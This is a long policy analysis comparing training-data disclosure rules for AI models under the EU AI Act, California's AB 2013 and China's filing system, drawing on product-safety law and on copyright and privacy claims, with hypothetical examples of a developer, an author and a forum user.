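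OpenAI wrote that the types and quantities of data in Astra's summary also apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. Broad answers make this statement easier to keep accurate. Astra is already in the highest band for all four modalities, so further training could not change its band.

Providers of models released before August 2025, whose summaries are due by August 2027, may omit information if they cannot find it despite their best efforts or if retrieving it would be disproportionately burdensome. They must state and justify each omission in the summary. Companies releasing new models do not get this general allowance, although some fields require only information that is practicable to obtain. They therefore need to keep records while they collect the data.

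### What regulators and downstream developers see

The confidential technical documentation covers some of what the public summary omits. The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) requires a detailed description of how the provider developed the model, including the type and origin of the data and how the provider cleaned and filtered them. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires a shorter account for downstream developers, which also covers the type, origin and curation of the data.

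Companies that follow the Code of Practice can record all this in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Each item has boxes showing whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream developers. The main differences for Larkfield-1 would be as follows.

| Information | Public summary | Form: downstream developers | Form: AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Not included | 1.2 × 10^13 tokens |
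| Large public datasets | Three names | General category | General category |
| Crawled domains | 200,000 names | General category | General category |
| How Larkfield obtained and selected data | Partial, mostly about crawling | Not included | About 300 words |
| Cleaning and other processing | Opt-outs and illegal content | About 300 words | The same 300 words |
| Checks for unsuitable sources | Illegal content only | Not included | About 400 words |
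| Checks for bias | Not included | Not included | About 200 words |

Developers would tell national authorities the amount of text to one significant figure, for example 1 × 10^13 tokens. They would also give both kinds of regulator a 200-word description of the data's subject matter, geography and languages.

At the recommended lengths, the confidential form's descriptions of the data come to about 1,400 words. The form has no field for the exact mix of data or for a list of datasets, and the public summary is more specific about public datasets and crawled domains. The form is more informative about method, since a regulator can read why Larkfield chose its data and how it looked for bias, while the public summary gives outsiders mostly a list of sources.

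Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the AI Office receives particular items from the form only on request. It must state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. It can also request additional information, which could presumably include the exact mix. Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after they place the model on the market. They give downstream developers the relevant parts unprompted, and normally have 14 days to answer further questions.

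The split between public and confidential information exists partly to protect trade secrets. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires officials to keep what they receive confidential, so providers can give them details they would not want competitors to see. The documents also have different purposes. Regulators need to check whether the provider complies with the law, and a downstream developer needs to know whether the model suits its product. The Commission designed the public summary mainly to help people exercise their rights, including copyright and data protection, and to support research and competition. It mentions risks and harms from the data only as something researchers might study.

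The open-source exemption frees the developers of many models from the confidential documentation requirements, so the public summary may be the only record of their training data that the law requires.

### California's twelve items

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required a public summary of training data since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems and services, while the EU duty covers general-purpose models. The bill's text, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, requires a developer to post documentation on its website before making a system available to Californians, whether free or paid. The law applies to systems released since January 2022 and requires new documentation before each substantial modification.

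Under California's law, fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification, so the law covers many companies that the EU rule does not. Suppose a language-teaching company trains someone else's model on a few million words of lessons and materially improves the model's performance. The company would have to document the lessons in California, but in the EU it would almost certainly remain a downstream developer and not have to provide a summary. California's law has no exemption for small companies or open-source developers.

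The law exempts systems whose only purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, systems whose only purpose is operating aircraft in US airspace, and systems developed for national security or defence that are available only to federal bodies. Developers of all other systems must cover twelve items in their documentation.

| AB 2013 item | Closest part of the EU template |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets and top crawled domains |
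| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | None |
| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers | Three size bands per modality |
| 4. Types of data points, such as the labels used | Types of content and languages |
| 5. Whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | No direct question, but a description of how the provider respects opt-outs |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Questions on licensed and other private datasets |
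| 7. Whether the data include personal information | Questions on user data |
| 8. Whether the data include aggregate consumer information | None |
| 9. Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Opt-outs and illegal content only |
| 10. When the developer collected the data | Period of crawling and latest acquisition date |
| 11. When the developer first used the datasets | None |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data generation | The same question, plus the names of some of the models |

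California's law covers a few more subjects, but half of its items only require a developer to answer yes or no. For any company that trains on the open web, the answers on copyright and personal information are obviously yes. Those questions are more useful when asked of a small developer with a narrow dataset, because the answer could be no.

The law sets no standard form for these disclosures. OpenAI wrote a few paragraphs covering all its systems, Anthropic used a numbered list, and the writing-software company QuillBot set out its *AI Models and Training Data* page as questions in a help centre. These differences make it harder for consumers to compare competing systems, which was lawmakers' original aim according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), citing the state Assembly's analysis.

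OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements would not help a consumer much. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and audiovisual content from public data, partners, users, human trainers and synthetic data. It gives about 2018 as the start of data collection, but OpenAI's EU summary for Astra dates its crawled data from about March 2013. The earlier date may refer to the age of the web pages rather than when OpenAI copied them, but OpenAI doesn't explain either date.

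Anthropic's statement is longer but not necessarily more informative. The blogger Johnston quotes it in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* as describing "billions of tokens", while Anthropic's EU summary for Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion. Anthropic referred readers to its models' system cards for the period when it collected public data. Johnston checked the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the latest publicly released model, and found no such period. He also found no dates of first use. He still thought Anthropic's statement might be the best among its peers.

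The law firm Goodwin's comparison, *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), found that neither company had named a specific dataset. That may be lawful, since AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary" of the datasets. Parker's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the law does not define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism. The law sets no penalty and assigns no agency to check the statements. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

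In January 2026, Goodwin expected other developers to base their statements on OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and thought it was unclear how California would enforce the law. By then, xAI had sued the state's attorney general, arguing that the law was unconstitutional.

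## The product-safety case for documentation before release

A developer knows where its training data came from, but its customers and regulators do not, and they cannot work it out from the finished model. A chemist can test the paint on a toy for lead, but nobody can recover ten trillion tokens of text from a model's parameters. People who want to regulate models like other products therefore conclude that the developer should have to document its training data before release.

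Economists call this gap an information asymmetry, and it can make careful work unprofitable. Suppose one developer spends months removing medical records from its data and a competitor does not. Customers who cannot tell the difference have no reason to pay more for the cleaner model. A required record of the filtering, if people can trust it, lets customers reward the extra work.

The best time to document training data is while collecting it. An engineer who downloads a dataset can note its source, date and licence in a few minutes. Three years later, someone has to search old storage for the same facts and question colleagues who may have left. The EU accounts for this problem by allowing gaps in the summaries for older models. Early records are also more believable, because the person writing them does not yet know which lawsuit or accident they will have to explain.

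Waiting until something goes wrong is especially risky with AI models. A toy company can recall its toys, but a developer that has published a model's parameters cannot get the copies back. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?*, part of a study of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), similarly argues that enforcement often comes too late to repair the harm. Review before sale shifts the burden of proof from the public to the manufacturer, which must show that its product is safe.

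A weakness of the argument is that it assumes the maker understands its product, while a model developer's staff have read almost none of the training data. They know which sources they used and how they filtered them. They could sample the data to estimate what else it contains, but may not do so unless required to. Defenders of documentation can fairly count this as another reason for a legal duty.

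### How other products reach the market

Most EU product law leaves the checking to the manufacturer. Before a company sells a toy robot in the EU, for example, it tests the robot against the safety requirements in the law, usually by following European technical standards. It puts the design drawings, risk analysis and test results into a technical file. This process is called conformity assessment. The company then signs a declaration that the robot complies and prints the CE mark on the robot. No official has to see the file before the robot goes on sale. The company keeps the file for ten years, and national inspectors, known as market surveillance authorities, can demand it at any time and order unsafe toys off the shelves.

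For riskier products, such as pacemakers, an outside organisation called a notified body has to examine the manufacturer's documents and quality controls before sale. Notified bodies are often private companies, and the manufacturer pays them.

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traces the reasoning to a 2008 EU decision on product rules, which holds that the manufacturer is "best placed to carry out the complete conformity assessment procedure" because it knows the design and production process in detail. The information gap that justifies documentation therefore also leads the EU to let manufacturers assess their own products. Relying on manufacturers works badly when they lie. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while its files described medical-grade gel, and its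 notified body did not discover the fraud.

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, has a stricter entry rule, known as "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit data on its properties and hazards. The required tests increase with the tonnage, a rough proxy for how many people the substance could reach, much as the AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability. Before the company can start selling, the agency checks that the dossier is complete but does not assess the quality of the science. It later examines a share of the dossiers in depth, and the EU has raised the minimum share from 5% to 20%.

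Medicines face the toughest check. A company must submit its plans to the FDA before it tests a new drug on people, and the agency can stop the trial. After the trials, FDA staff study the results and decide whether the company can sell the drug. *Safe before sale* (2023), a proposal from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute for applying FDA methods to AI, says the agency can also see patient data, inspect companies at will and require them to report harm after a drug goes on sale. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency does the equivalent scientific assessment.

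### What the AI Act borrows

Much of the AI Act's vocabulary comes from EU product law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) traces "placing on the market", "provider", "authorised representative" and "harmonised standard" to the 2008 decision, and describes the Act as one module in the EU's product-safety system.

The resemblance is closest for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs. Their providers will have to compile a technical file, carry out a conformity assessment and apply a CE mark. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the Commission's draft required an outside assessor only for biometric identification and let other providers assess their own systems. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems can still do so under the final Act.

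Technical standards matter under self-assessment because they define what a company tests. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that these standards are private, non-binding rules, and that some academics and civil society groups distrust the way standards bodies adopt them. Nevertheless, a company that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's text of Article 53 extends this presumption to providers of general-purpose models, once suitable standards exist.

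The duties for general-purpose models are less like product-safety law. Like a toy company, the provider prepares technical documentation in advance and shows it to regulators on request. But the models need no conformity assessment or CE mark, and first-tier models have few requirements to conform to. A toy company's documents support its claim that the toy meets safety requirements, such as limits on lead, whereas Article 53 requires documents without limiting how dangerous the model or its data can be. A provider that filtered out only illegal content could still have an adequate training-data summary if it accurately described what it did.

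The summary is also a declaration that no regulator has to approve before release.

| Document | Check before sale | Later checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical file for a toy | Usually the manufacturer's own | Inspectors can demand the file and test the toy |
| Technical file for a pacemaker | A notified body examines it | Audits by the notified body, and inspections |
| REACH dossier for a chemical | The chemicals agency checks that it is complete | The agency examines a share of dossiers in depth |
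| Application for a new medicine | A public authority assesses the evidence and decides | Inspections and reports of side effects |
| Training-data summary | None by a regulator | The AI Office can demand corrections and impose fines |
| Risk assessment for a second-tier model | Outside evaluators normally take part, but no regulator has to approve it | The AI Office can question the provider and intervene |

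Even a completeness check as modest as the one in REACH would make a difference. An official with no knowledge of machine learning could have compared OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra with the template's instructions, noticed that the list of crawled domains was missing, and returned the form before release. OpenAI would then have had a strong commercial reason to supply the list or justify leaving it out. The check would not have revealed whether the list was accurate.

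### Building on someone else's model

Downstream developers have their own claim to information about a model, because they are responsible for products whose most important component they did not make. The European Commission's *Recital 101* gives this as a reason for the Act's transparency rules, since businesses need to understand a model well both to build it into their products and to meet their own legal duties.

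From December 2027, the recruitment firm that builds a CV-sorting tool on Claude will have to guard against discrimination and show that the tool is accurate. For common errors, running thousands of test CVs through the tool gives better evidence than any description of the training data. But some facts are hard to discover through testing. If Anthropic had trained the model on the public test that the firm uses to check for bias, a good score might only reflect memorized answers. If the training data contained very little Maltese or Estonian, the firm would want to know before deciding which languages to test most heavily.

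Similarly, under REACH, a supplier of a hazardous solvent sends a safety data sheet to the paint factory that uses it, so the factory does not have to repeat the toxicity tests.

Sharing information can also prevent much duplicated work. If 2,000 businesses built on one model and each spent 50 hours investigating its data, they would spend 100,000 hours and mostly find the same things. The provider could answer their common questions once. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, agrees that giving one company the main responsibility before release can avoid duplicated compliance. A fault in the model also spreads to every product that depends on it, which is why the Ada Lovelace Institute warns about a single point of failure.

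The supply-chain argument is a good one for detailed private documentation but a weaker one for the public summary. The recruitment firm needs to know about test contamination and language coverage, and it could learn little about either from 200,000 domain names. Yet the Commission's documentation form gives downstream developers few details about the data. If the argument is right, their part of the form most needs expanding.

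### China's checks before release

China comes closest to checking training data before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an official filing for services that could influence public opinion. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice these requirements apply to all public-facing AI services. The paper describes the system as a form of approval before market entry, since a company that fails to file may be unable to launch a service, or may have to withdraw one already launched.

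Chinese regulators publish little about the procedure. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (2024), the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise reconstructed it from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers. A company submits its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and a report on its own safety assessment. It also gives the provincial internet regulator an account for testing the model. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes repeatedly. Scholars disagree about whether to call this registration or licensing, but regulators can evidently delay a launch until they are satisfied.

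The number of filings has grown quickly. Bit Wise gives a total of 190 models in August 2024. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had been filed, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest notice on completed filings from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Another 955 applications had completed a simpler local registration because they use a model that has already been filed. These products must display the model's name and either its filing number or their own registration number, so that users can trace a product to the model that officials reviewed.

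The standard now in force for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect in November 2025 and sets out checks at several stages:

1. Before collecting data, the company takes a random sample from each source, such as a website or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it must not use the source.
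2. After collecting the data, it samples each source again and applies the same 5% limit.
3. It filters all the data before training, for example with keywords or software that classifies text.
4. It then tests the result for each type of data, such as text or images. People check at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass.

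The standard also covers records of where the data came from. An assessor picks at least 1,000 items that the company collected itself and looks for details such as the source and time of collection. The assessor then checks 100 of them for material whose owners had forbidden collection. For purchased data, the assessor reviews at least 10% of the transactions for a valid contract and the seller's assurance about the data's source, quality and safety. In the EU summary, a provider must describe how it respected opt-outs, but nobody has to test that description on a sample.

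The 5% limits are in the main text of the Chinese standard, while the sample sizes and the 96% and 98% pass rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended rather than mandatory. But Pi and colleagues found that the standard is in practice the benchmark for filing, so a company that ignores it may have trouble launching.

Checking samples works much better for measuring common problems than for finding rare, dangerous ones. Suppose a company has ten billion web documents. If 4% of the 4,000 that people check are unacceptable, the true share is probably between 3.4% and 4.6%, which is precise enough to catch a company that has hardly filtered its data. But if 10,000 of the ten billion documents, or one in a million, explain how to make viruses more infectious, the chance that even one appears among the 4,000 is only about 0.4%. The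 software check would cover about 1,000 of them, provided the company had designed the software to recognise them, but the data could still pass with 20 million bad documents in that sample.

Chinese regulators mostly look for common political problems. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that incites people to subvert state power or harms the national image. Others include discrimination, copyright infringement and privacy violations. The standard is based on TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which also told developers to pay attention to more extreme dangers. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* reports that these included self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, and that the draft national standard dropped the reference. The final list of 31 risks does not mention them either.

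It is also unclear how closely officials check the companies' work. They apparently read reports and test the finished model, while companies do most of the data sampling. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. The latest notice lists 133 new filings in September and October 2026, more than two a day, although provincial offices share the work. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, questions whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so often. Some local governments even reward registration, with Shenzhen offering up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

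China's experience shows that a government can require checks on training data before release without stopping companies from launching hundreds of services a year. It is much weaker evidence that such checks prevent serious harm. Chinese regulators publish very little of what they receive, mostly each service's name, purpose and operator, so a Chinese author learns less from the filing than a European author does from a completed EU template.

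### Where the comparison with other products breaks down

A regulator can ask whether a pacemaker does its one job safely, but general-purpose models have no single job to check. The AI Now Institute (2024) therefore concludes that FDA methods fit finished applications best, and that regulators face "potentially intractable challenges" when they apply those methods to the underlying models. The FDA's record supports the first part of that conclusion, because the AI medical devices it has approved each had a defined medical use. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI models, the agency had approved more than 800 such devices by May 2024.

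The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes two stages of approval. A regulator would examine the model before release, the most obvious point at which risks can spread, and specialist agencies would then approve the riskiest applications. Before either stage, developers would have to notify regulators of large training runs and document the data used for pre-training and fine-tuning.

REACH suggests a less demanding answer. Chemicals also have many uses, and the EU does not expect manufacturers to foresee them all. A company that manufactures more than ten tonnes of a hazardous substance a year has to describe the conditions for using it safely, but only for the uses it supports. A factory with a different use can ask the supplier to cover it, and may otherwise have to do its own assessment. An AI provider could similarly state which uses, languages and groups of people it had tested the model for,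 and leave businesses with unusual uses to do more testing. This would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, but it would show honest businesses more clearly what the provider had already checked.

The lack of agreed tests is a harder problem. Toxicologists have standard tests for whether a chemical burns skin or kills fish, but no comparable set of tests can show that a model is safe in general. The Ada Lovelace Institute conceded in 2023 that the exact risks were unclear and that methods for modelling them were poor or did not exist. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, argues that requiring models to be "proven safe" sounds comforting but leaves unclear what safety means. Its other main objection is that approval would restrict speech.

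Defenders of approval answer that regulators can develop the tests as they go. The FDA agrees a testing plan with each company and varies the evidence it requires, and the AI Now Institute thinks similar flexibility could make AI rules less burdensome. *Certified Safe* favours approval for frontier models, but recommends preparatory steps before any regulator tries it. That seems sensible, since a regulator without good tests could block safe models, or approve dangerous ones and give the public false confidence.

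A regulator that cannot yet say how safe is safe enough can still use documentation to compare developers' records, see which filters they used and ask why one of them skipped a common precaution. But the files for toys and chemicals consist largely of test results, while a training-data summary is closer to a list of ingredients. Its value for safety depends on how well the data predicts what a model can do, which is disputed. The product-safety argument therefore applies better to the technical documentation and risk assessments, which include test results.

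Models also change much faster than most regulated products. A drug company sells the same molecule for decades, while leading AI developers release new versions every few months and may adjust a model between releases. A year-long approval process would often finish after the model was out of date.

One reply is to document some changes in advance. The FDA can approve a plan for future updates to an AI medical device, so updates that follow the plan need no new approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that AI developers likewise record the modifications they expect to make. China's standard calls for a new in-house safety assessment after important updates, and companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days. The EU's normal six-month interval for updating training-data summaries is slow by comparison.

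These measures handle changes the developer plans, but they do little about unexpected uses and failures, which are often discovered only after release. CERRE argues that rigid divisions of responsibility become counterproductive at that point, and that everyone who builds or uses the product should share information about problems. The recruitment firm may be the first to notice that its tool ranks older applicants unfairly, but only Anthropic can check whether the cause lies in Claude's training data, and only if it kept the records.

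## The case of rightsholders and data subjects for fuller disclosure

A person can have a legal claim against a model's provider even if the model never harms anyone. Copyright lets authors control many uses of their work, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people, whom it calls data subjects, rights over information about them. To use these rights, both groups first need to know which companies hold their material, and tests of the finished model seldom reveal that.

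*Sufficiently detailed* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024), written for Open Future and Mozilla, makes this argument. Recital 107 says the training data summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and the paper takes "others" to include data subjects, researchers, consumers and victims of discrimination. The paper accepts that providers cannot publish all their training data, because much of it is private or copyrighted. But people need a good description of the data even more when they can't inspect it.

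### An author looks for her work

Suppose a Danish travel writer has published 600 articles on her website, essays in a large magazine and one book. She wants to know whether Larkfield, the hypothetical company from earlier, trained its model on any of them.

The magazine's domain is on Larkfield's list, so she knows that Larkfield's crawler copied something from it, but not whether it copied her essays. Her own site isn't on the list, either because Larkfield skipped it or because it ranks too low. She finds 400 of her articles in the public web archive that Larkfield names, but can't tell how many Larkfield kept. Her book could be in one of the forty unnamed datasets.

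She then has to work out whether Larkfield broke the law. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the owner hasn't reserved the rights. The AI Act treats text and data mining as including AI training. The writer added an opt-out to her website in March 2025, while Larkfield's crawler ran from January 2024 to June 2026. If it copied her articles in 2024, the directive probably allowed it, but if it copied them in 2026, it ignored her opt-out. The summary gives only the crawler's full date range, so she can't tell which happened.

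She can ask Larkfield, but the Commission only recommends that providers answer such questions. If she sues, she will need evidence that Larkfield used her work. A court may order disclosure, but usually only after she presents reasonable evidence of her own.

Rightsholders can struggle to show that a model was trained on their work. When the Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, the Budapest court asked the EU's Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the Court not to answer those two, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The opinion does not bind the Court.

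The case is an imperfect test of what better disclosure could achieve. The publisher's special right covers only "online use" of press articles, and Szpunar also thought that training was not such a use, so proof of training would not have been enough. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) calls the Hungarian court's questions poorly drafted. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the claim concerns chatbot answers from June 2023 to May 2024. Google does not have to publish summaries for models of that age until August 2027.

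The location of the copying is another obstacle. If Larkfield did all of it in Canada, EU copyright law might not apply, however strong the writer's evidence.

### Opt-outs and the Code's copyright chapter

The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice is meant to prevent some of these disputes. Companies that sign it promise to adopt a copyright policy, avoid bypassing paywalls, exclude known piracy sites from their crawls, reduce the risk that models reproduce protected works, and handle complaints. The writer could complain to a signatory that its crawler ignored her opt-out, but the company would not have to give her a list of the articles it used.

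Signatories' crawlers must also obey robots.txt files. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) adds that signatories must respect other suitable machine-readable opt-outs, and that the Commission is working with companies and rightsholders to agree on which ones qualify. Non-signatories such as Meta and xAI must still respect rights reservations under the Act.

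Robots.txt applies to a site rather than a work. The writer can edit the file on her own site, but only the magazine can edit the one that covers her essays, and she has no control over a site with a pirated copy of her book. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) says that there is no agreed standard for opt-outs and that companies do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposes a standard and an EU registry.

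The Commission is finishing a study of such a registry, which would use digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a work's content, so a company could recognise the writer's essay on any website. Slightly edited copies and excerpts may be harder to match. *Copyright & AI* (Wham, 2026), an article for a project of the technology industry association CCIA, opposes compulsory opt-out mechanisms that it considers flawed and prefers international standards.

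### A data subject looks for his posts

Suppose a nurse in Lisbon once wrote about his depression on a patients' forum under his real name. He is better placed than the writer in one respect, because under the GDPR he can ask any company whether it holds data about him, and the company normally has a month to respond. He can also ask it to correct or delete the data.

He has trouble knowing whom to ask. If the forum is on Larkfield's list of domains, he has a good reason to write to Larkfield. If the forum is too small to appear on any provider's list, he has to write to dozens of companies, most of which may never have copied his posts.

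Larkfield might reply that it cannot find one man in 12 trillion tokens. Warso and colleagues report that some providers have made similar claims, but that a task force of EU privacy regulators rejected technical impossibility as an excuse. They also note that researchers have built search indexes over large training datasets and can look up names, addresses and phone numbers. A search could still miss a misspelled name or return posts by someone else with the same name, so the nurse might have to supply his forum username.

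If Larkfield finds the posts, it can delete them from its dataset, but it would have much more trouble removing what the model has already learned from them. Providers often argue that this doesn't matter if the model never repeats the information. Warso and colleagues disagree, because the European Court of Human Rights treats storing data about someone's private life as an interference with privacy, even if the data is never used. The judgment they cite concerned police keeping fingerprints and DNA, which is very different from a web crawl, and they accept that the human rights convention does not directly bind companies. More practically, they point out that models sometimes memorise and repeat training data.

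The writer and the nurse would sometimes want different kinds of disclosure. A public list of every page in the training data would help the writer find her articles, but it could show strangers that the nurse had posted on a forum about depression.

### What the Commission left out of the blueprint

Warso and colleagues ended their paper with a blueprint for the summary. The Commission's template follows the blueprint's broad approach, including the categories of data source and the coverage of both pre-training and post-training, but the Commission removed or weakened much of the detail.

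| Blueprint, 2024 | Template, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Total size in tokens or works, and in gigabytes | Three broad bands for each kind of data |
| Every dataset, with its share of the total | Names of large public datasets, without shares |
| Top 5% of domains or 100,000 domains, weighted, for each kind of data | Top 10% of domains across all kinds of data |
| Who supplied licensed data, and whether the licence is exclusive | Whether the provider has licences, and for which kinds of data |
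| Legal basis for using personal data, and methods of anonymising it | No equivalent field |
| Filtering methods, including the cut-off for keeping content | General description of how the provider removes illegal content |
| How the provider recruited people to label data and checked their work | No equivalent field |
| Any ethical review, with its outcome | No equivalent field |

Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) blames the template's shortcomings on industry lobbying and the Commission's preference for simple rules. It especially criticises the single list of domains, because the template doesn't explain how to compare text with pictures. If one site supplies 10,000 photographs of 200 kilobytes each and another supplies 50,000 articles of 5 kilobytes, the photography site provides eight times as much data, but the news site provides five times as many items. A provider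 could choose whichever measure hides the sources it would rather not disclose.

The blueprint was stricter than the template in some ways, but it would have let Larkfield list fewer domains. Larkfield crawled 2 million, so it would have had to list 100,000 for text, half as many as it lists under the template. Neither list would include the travel writer's site. The blueprint would have been much more useful to the nurse, who could have read how Larkfield anonymised forum posts, and to researchers looking for bias. Writers with little-known websites need information about individual works, but Open Future and Mozilla did not ask providers to list those works.

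### Parliament's list and its presumption of use

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. In the preamble, Parliament demands an "itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training". In the numbered recommendations, it asks more generally for documentation of sources, which providers would give to a trusted intermediary such as the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO). According to the preamble, the office could then notify rightsholders that a company had used their work.

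Parliament also wants companies to keep detailed records of the crawling their products do to answer users' questions, and to make their crawlers identify themselves to website owners. The travel writer could then see in her server's records which company had visited, although a visit would not prove that the company trained on the page.

The most forceful recommendation is a presumption of use. Normally, the writer would have to prove that she owns an article and that Larkfield copied it, although most of the evidence of copying is on Larkfield's computers. Under Parliament's proposal, a case could proceed like this:

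1. The writer proves that she owns the copyright.
2. She shows that Larkfield has not fully met its transparency duties, for example because it published no itemised list.
3. The court assumes that Larkfield used the article.
4. Larkfield can rebut the assumption, for instance by searching its records and showing that the article is not there.

The presumption covers only whether Larkfield used the work. If Larkfield cannot rebut it, the company could presumably still argue that the text and data mining exception made the use lawful.

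Communia's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) reports that the presumption was originally irrebuttable, so a company could have lost even with proof that it had never copied the article. Communia, which campaigns for the public domain, considers the final version more proportionate. The final version is still very broad. Read literally, it would let an author rely on the presumption against a provider that never used their work, if the provider had left a few works off a list of billions and so had not "fully complied". According to the preamble, the presumption should apply "under certain conditions", which Parliament leaves the Commission to work out.

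The presumption would probably help organisations more than individual authors. Suppose a licence for the writer's articles would have cost €2,000, and each side spends €40,000 on lawyers. EU law generally makes the loser pay the winner's reasonable costs, so she gains €2,000 if she wins and loses €80,000 if she doesn't. She needs about a 98% chance of winning to break even. An organisation representing 10,000 similar authors would have €20 million at stake, and if its costs were the same, it would need less than a 1% chance of winning to break even. GESAC's *European Parliament’s Committee calls for legislative intervention to protect authors’ rights* welcomed the idea, as one might expect from a group representing authors' societies that license works collectively.

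Parliament also recommends that providers pay the reasonable costs of rightsholders who win. This adds little to the existing rule, and it wouldn't protect the writer if she lost.

### What the Commission has done since

The resolution is not binding. Parliament can ask the European Commission to propose a law, but it cannot propose one itself. In its reply, the Commission did not endorse the presumption or mention it by name. It described the existing template, repeated that providers should voluntarily answer rightsholders' questions, and promised to explore "complementary mechanisms" for getting rightsholders the information they need. It is also preparing a review of the copyright directive.

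The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment* includes a section on licensing and enforcement for generative AI. It ran from 29 September to 3 November 2026, so any proposal based on the answers is still some way from becoming law.

Technology companies would prefer the Commission to stop there. In Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP’s report on AI and copyright*, CCIA Europe warns of a "compliance tax" that would hurt start-ups and argues that the EU should enforce its existing rules. Enforcement would help some authors without a new law, for instance if the AI Office demanded the domain list that OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lacks, but that list would still leave out most small websites.

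### Proposals in the UK and the US Congress

In 2025, the UK's House of Lords voted repeatedly for amendments, led by the film-maker Beeban Kidron, to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they use. The government opposed the amendments, and the House of Commons rejected them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead required ministers to report on copyright and AI, including transparency, by March 2026, and their report did not create a disclosure duty.

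In the US, Adam Schiff introduced a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to send the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works used to train a model before releasing it. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Schiff, now a senator, proposed a similar requirement with John Curtis in February 2026.

Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act, which he reintroduced in July 2025, is narrower. A copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used her work could get a subpoena for the relevant training records. If the developer refused to comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work. This avoids the main problem with the European presumption, because the developer would be penalised for ignoring a particular request rather than for a gap in a huge list. Both current bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

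### Can anyone list every work?

Copyright arises automatically, so almost every blog post, product photograph and forum comment in a web crawl may belong to someone. At an average of 1,000 tokens a page, Larkfield's text would fill about 12 billion pages, and the company could not identify the owner of each one. Many authors are anonymous or untraceable, so Larkfield could not buy a licence from them.

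Defenders of disclosure can reply that Larkfield doesn't need to identify the owners. It could record each page's web address and the date it copied the page, and leave owners to look for their own work. But developers usually remove duplicates before training. If fifty sites carried the writer's essay, Larkfield might keep only the copy from a site she had never heard of, and she would not find it by searching for her own web address.

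A searchable index of the text would solve this problem. The Allen Institute for AI already lets people match passages from its models' answers against trillions of tokens of training data, though this is easier for the institute because it publishes that data anyway. A commercial provider could require users to paste in a passage of at least thirty words and then report only whether it found a match. The writer could check her essays, but a stranger who typed in the nurse's name would learn nothing.

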